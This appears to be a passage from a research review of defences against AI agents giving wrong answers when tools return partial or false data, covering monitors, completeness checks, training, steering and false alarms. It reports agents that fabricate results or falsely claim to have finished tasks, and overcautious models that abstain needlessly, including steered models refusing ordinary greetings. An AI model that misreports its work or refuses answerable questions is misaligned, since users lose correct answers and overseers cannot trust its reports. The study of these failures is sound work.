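| Defence | Wrong, faulty server | Correct, working server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Advice to be cautious, with permission to abstain | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning that the count failed a check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
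| Both | 18.2% | 83.5% |

Neither measure did much alone, but together they prevented about three quarters of the wrong answers. With both in place, the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the model. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction may have failed on partial data because it allowed agents to report a problem but gave them no evidence of one.

### Checking answers against tool results

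Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor that checks an agent's work. Once a tool reports an error, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times. The final answer then goes through four checks:

1. Grounding: a program looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. Surface: if the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate it.
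3. Recompute: if the task asks for a sum, average or count, the program recalculates it from the retrieved rows and rejects a mismatch. It does this before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. Drift: a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. These checks resemble Singh and Pawar's gates between agents, but they compare the answer with what the tools returned rather than with known correct values.

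The Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the drift check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Some of the improvement probably came from the advice, since the supervising model was stronger than any of the agents. The two Llama models gained the most, and the smaller one rose from 19% correct to 39%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

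The step-by-step review added the most overhead, with an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took about 11 steps.

Defences can also reject correct answers. An early version of the Monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The final version relies mostly on code, but its recompute check still rejected some correct answers when the task required a derived value, such as a total converted to another unit.

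Other evidence suggests that language models are poor at this kind of judgement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could detect agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the main benchmark, partly because they relied on confident closing statements. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

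The wrong total in the orders example would pass all four of the Monitor's checks. If the agent used a calculator, $24,300 appears in a tool result, so the answer is grounded. The answer states a value, and adding the 100 rows again gives the same sum. It also answers the user's question. The supervising model would not intervene, because no tool reported an error.

Kaynar and colleagues' results show the same weakness. With partial data, the Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the drift check had a rate of 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never acted. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* reports a similar problem in a deployed agent. In 96 of 99 failed turns in which the model wrote out a table, the rows were essentially genuine but were the wrong set.

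### Questioning plausible results

Yang and colleagues tested defences against tools that return plausible falsehoods. They gave six models one of three instructions:

- Compare: compare the result with existing knowledge and the requirements of the task.
- Verify: if the two conflict, use the tool again in a different way to look for independent evidence.
- Disclose: report conflicting evidence to the user and explain which claim the answer relies on.

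The table shows accuracy when the tool was right and adoption of the falsehood when it was wrong.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
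| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues prefer "verify", because it reduced adoption of false outputs for all three tools without lowering accuracy. Its effect on search was small, but a second search returned the same falsehood, so verifying had little chance to help. With the code executor, it helped most on calculations that models can easily do themselves. Adoption of false sums fell from 21.6% to 8.0%, while adoption of false logarithms fell only from 66.6% to 58.7%.

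When search results were correct, nearly all of the accuracy lost under the "compare" instruction came from one model. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than a percentage point. In the tests with false results, the share of questions on which Qwen received the planted value also fell, from 90% to 49%. Qwen may have been searching less and relying more on its memory, rather than doubting correct results.

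All three instructions depend on the model finding a conflict. A model doesn't already know a company's private orders, so $24,300 looks as reasonable as $51,000. The "verify" instruction could lead an agent to count the rows another way, but only if something had already indicated a problem.

A provider could instead label its tool's results. Yang and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told the models to consider the labels. The models adopted the false results 75.4% of the time without a label, 70.3% with a low-reliability label and 74.9% with a high-reliability label. Labels naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, reduced adoption to 71–72%. Without the instruction to consider them, labels had no significant effect.

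The researchers didn't attach labels to correct results, so we don't know how many correct results models would reject because of a "low" label. The provider also has to know which results are unreliable. A company would probably label its order database as highly reliable, and that label wouldn't help when a query returns only half of the orders.

### Further training and steering

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models to handle false search results. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same false result and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it. This reduced adoption of false results by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen3-30B, 1.4 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.1 in Gemma-4-31B. Only Qwen's reduction was clearly larger than chance, and Qwen's accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points.

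Training on examples of successful runs sometimes did harm. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was given correct results, and raised its adoption of false results by 12.1 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers had little effect on either measure.

These experiments used little data, including 327 pairs of responses for preference training, so they are weak evidence of what larger-scale training could do. Much larger improvements followed OpenAI's training on impossible tasks, but those tasks mostly involved missing inputs or broken tools, which are easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood.

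Rewarding abstention directly can backfire. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes search agents that earned a small fixed reward for refusing to answer. When agents were trained from scratch, a reward of 0.05 led them to refuse 99.9% of questions.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without further training. Yang and colleagues measured how activations differed after true and false results from the code executor, then added that difference while the model was answering. At a moderate strength, this reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%. The model still answered every problem correctly when the executor was right.

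At the highest strength, Qwen adopted only 3% of false results, but largely because it had stopped answering properly. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. Even the moderate strength harmed Gemma-4-31B, whose adoption fell by only 3 points while its accuracy with false results fell from 17% to 7%.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models towards abstention can also make them abstain in ordinary conversation. Steering raised abstention on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions to 88–98%, but it also raised abstention on conversational openers, which give no reason to abstain, from 8–14% to 64–90%. When a user wrote "Hey man, what's up?", one steered model replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

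### Checking that the result is complete

All of these defences fail on the orders example for the same reason. If another company's table contained only those 100 orders, the tool would return the same text, and $24,300 would be the correct total. A defence that examines only the question, the result and the answer can't distinguish the two cases, so if it rejects the wrong total, it must also reject the right one.

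A model might suspect a problem because 100 is a common page size, but to check, it would need information from outside the result, such as whether there is a second page.

A completeness check supplies that information by comparing the number of rows with an expected count before the agent uses them. The expected count might come from a separate count query or from the company's accounts. In this case, the check finds 100 rows instead of 200. The agent can then request the rest or report that its total covers only half the orders.

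Repeating the query wouldn't help if the tool returned the same 100 rows. When Dip and colleagues' software sent every request twice to a server with a persistent fault, 74.4% of answers were still wrong. On a separate set of tasks where the fault cleared after one call, sending every call twice raised task success from 39.9% to 60.4%, but it also repeated actions such as bookings and payments an average of 2.36 times per run.

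Dip and colleagues' own system, SilentGuard, uses several checks that any correctly working service should pass. For lists, it compares the number of records with the total the service reports. For counts, it sends extra queries and tests the following identity:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose 150 samples come from tumours, of which 60 passed quality control and 90 failed. If the service applies the quality filter, the queries for passed and failed samples return 60 and 90, which add up to the 150 returned by the query for all tumour samples. If the service ignores the filter, all three queries return 150, and the check fails because 150 + 150 is not 150.

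SilentGuard accepts only counts that pass its check and withholds a count that fails twice. With the faulty server, this reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, whereas a warning from the same check left 70.1% wrong. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, and nearly all the other responses were that the count could not be determined. Accuracy with the working server stayed at 84.9%.

To check that a result is complete, software needs a trustworthy count of how many records to expect, which many tools don't provide. Dip and colleagues asked 14 real services for more records per page than the services allow, and six returned fewer than requested without an error. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although the archive contained 4,772 matches. The tool had fetched at most 20 documents and reported the number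 it fetched, so comparing that number with the documents returned would not have revealed that any were missing.

Data can also disappear after the service has returned it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a system that limited tool results to 6,000 characters and cut 3,827 of 11,189 results to fit. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. A completeness check therefore has to examine what the model received, not just what the service sent. Dropping whole rows instead kept every field, but the software would still need to report any rows it dropped.

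Even a matching count doesn't guarantee the right data. The 200 rows could include duplicates or orders from the wrong year. If the database's index is missing half of the orders, the list and the count query might both return 100, and only an independent source, such as the accounts, would reveal the problem.

### False alarms and needless abstention

Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers it loses. Dip and colleagues estimated what would happen if a quarter of requests met a fault. Without a defence, agents would answer 90% of questions and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% of those wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, SilentGuard would prevent about 199 wrong answers and lose about 31 correct ones. On these figures, SilentGuard is worth using if preventing one wrong answer is worth more than about a sixth of a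 correct answer.

False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Dip and colleagues tested a language model as a judge and gave it the results of the consistency check. The judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a faulty server and 13.9% of runs with a working one. If 1% of 10,000 requests involved a faulty server, the judge would raise about 82 correct alarms and 1,376 false ones, so blocking every flagged result would be hard to justify.

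An exact check should raise far fewer false alarms. The count identity held for all 25 real queries the researchers tested, but that is a small sample. The identity can fail when a service estimates its totals or when the data changes between queries. A check against an expected row count can also reject correct data. If customers cancel three of 200 orders, the correct table has 197 rows, and a check that still expects 200 will reject it.

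How much accuracy is lost also depends on whether the model or software runs the check. When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but accuracy with a working server fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly declined to answer. When software ran the check and withheld only the counts that failed, accuracy with a working server was 98.1%.

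Prompts can also make models abstain needlessly. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Some models already abstain often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of questions acceptably, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated less, on 30.0% of questions compared with Gemma's 58.7%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* describes this as a serious limit on their usefulness and suggests that a model that declines should at least explain where to find the information.

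Software could also try to repair a result instead of withholding it. Dip and colleagues tested a version that recalculated a failed count in other ways. Agents using it answered correctly 57.3% of the time and wrongly 3.0% of the time on the faults it was designed for. On six new kinds of fault, the software alone returned a wrong count in 102 of 216 cases and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard, which withholds failed counts, returned 53 wrong counts on the same cases, all from faults that its check couldn't detect.

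Any set of checks based on past failures can miss new faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a deployed agent system for eight weeks. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks stopped 87% of known incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. The most effective way to detect faults was to have a person read the output.
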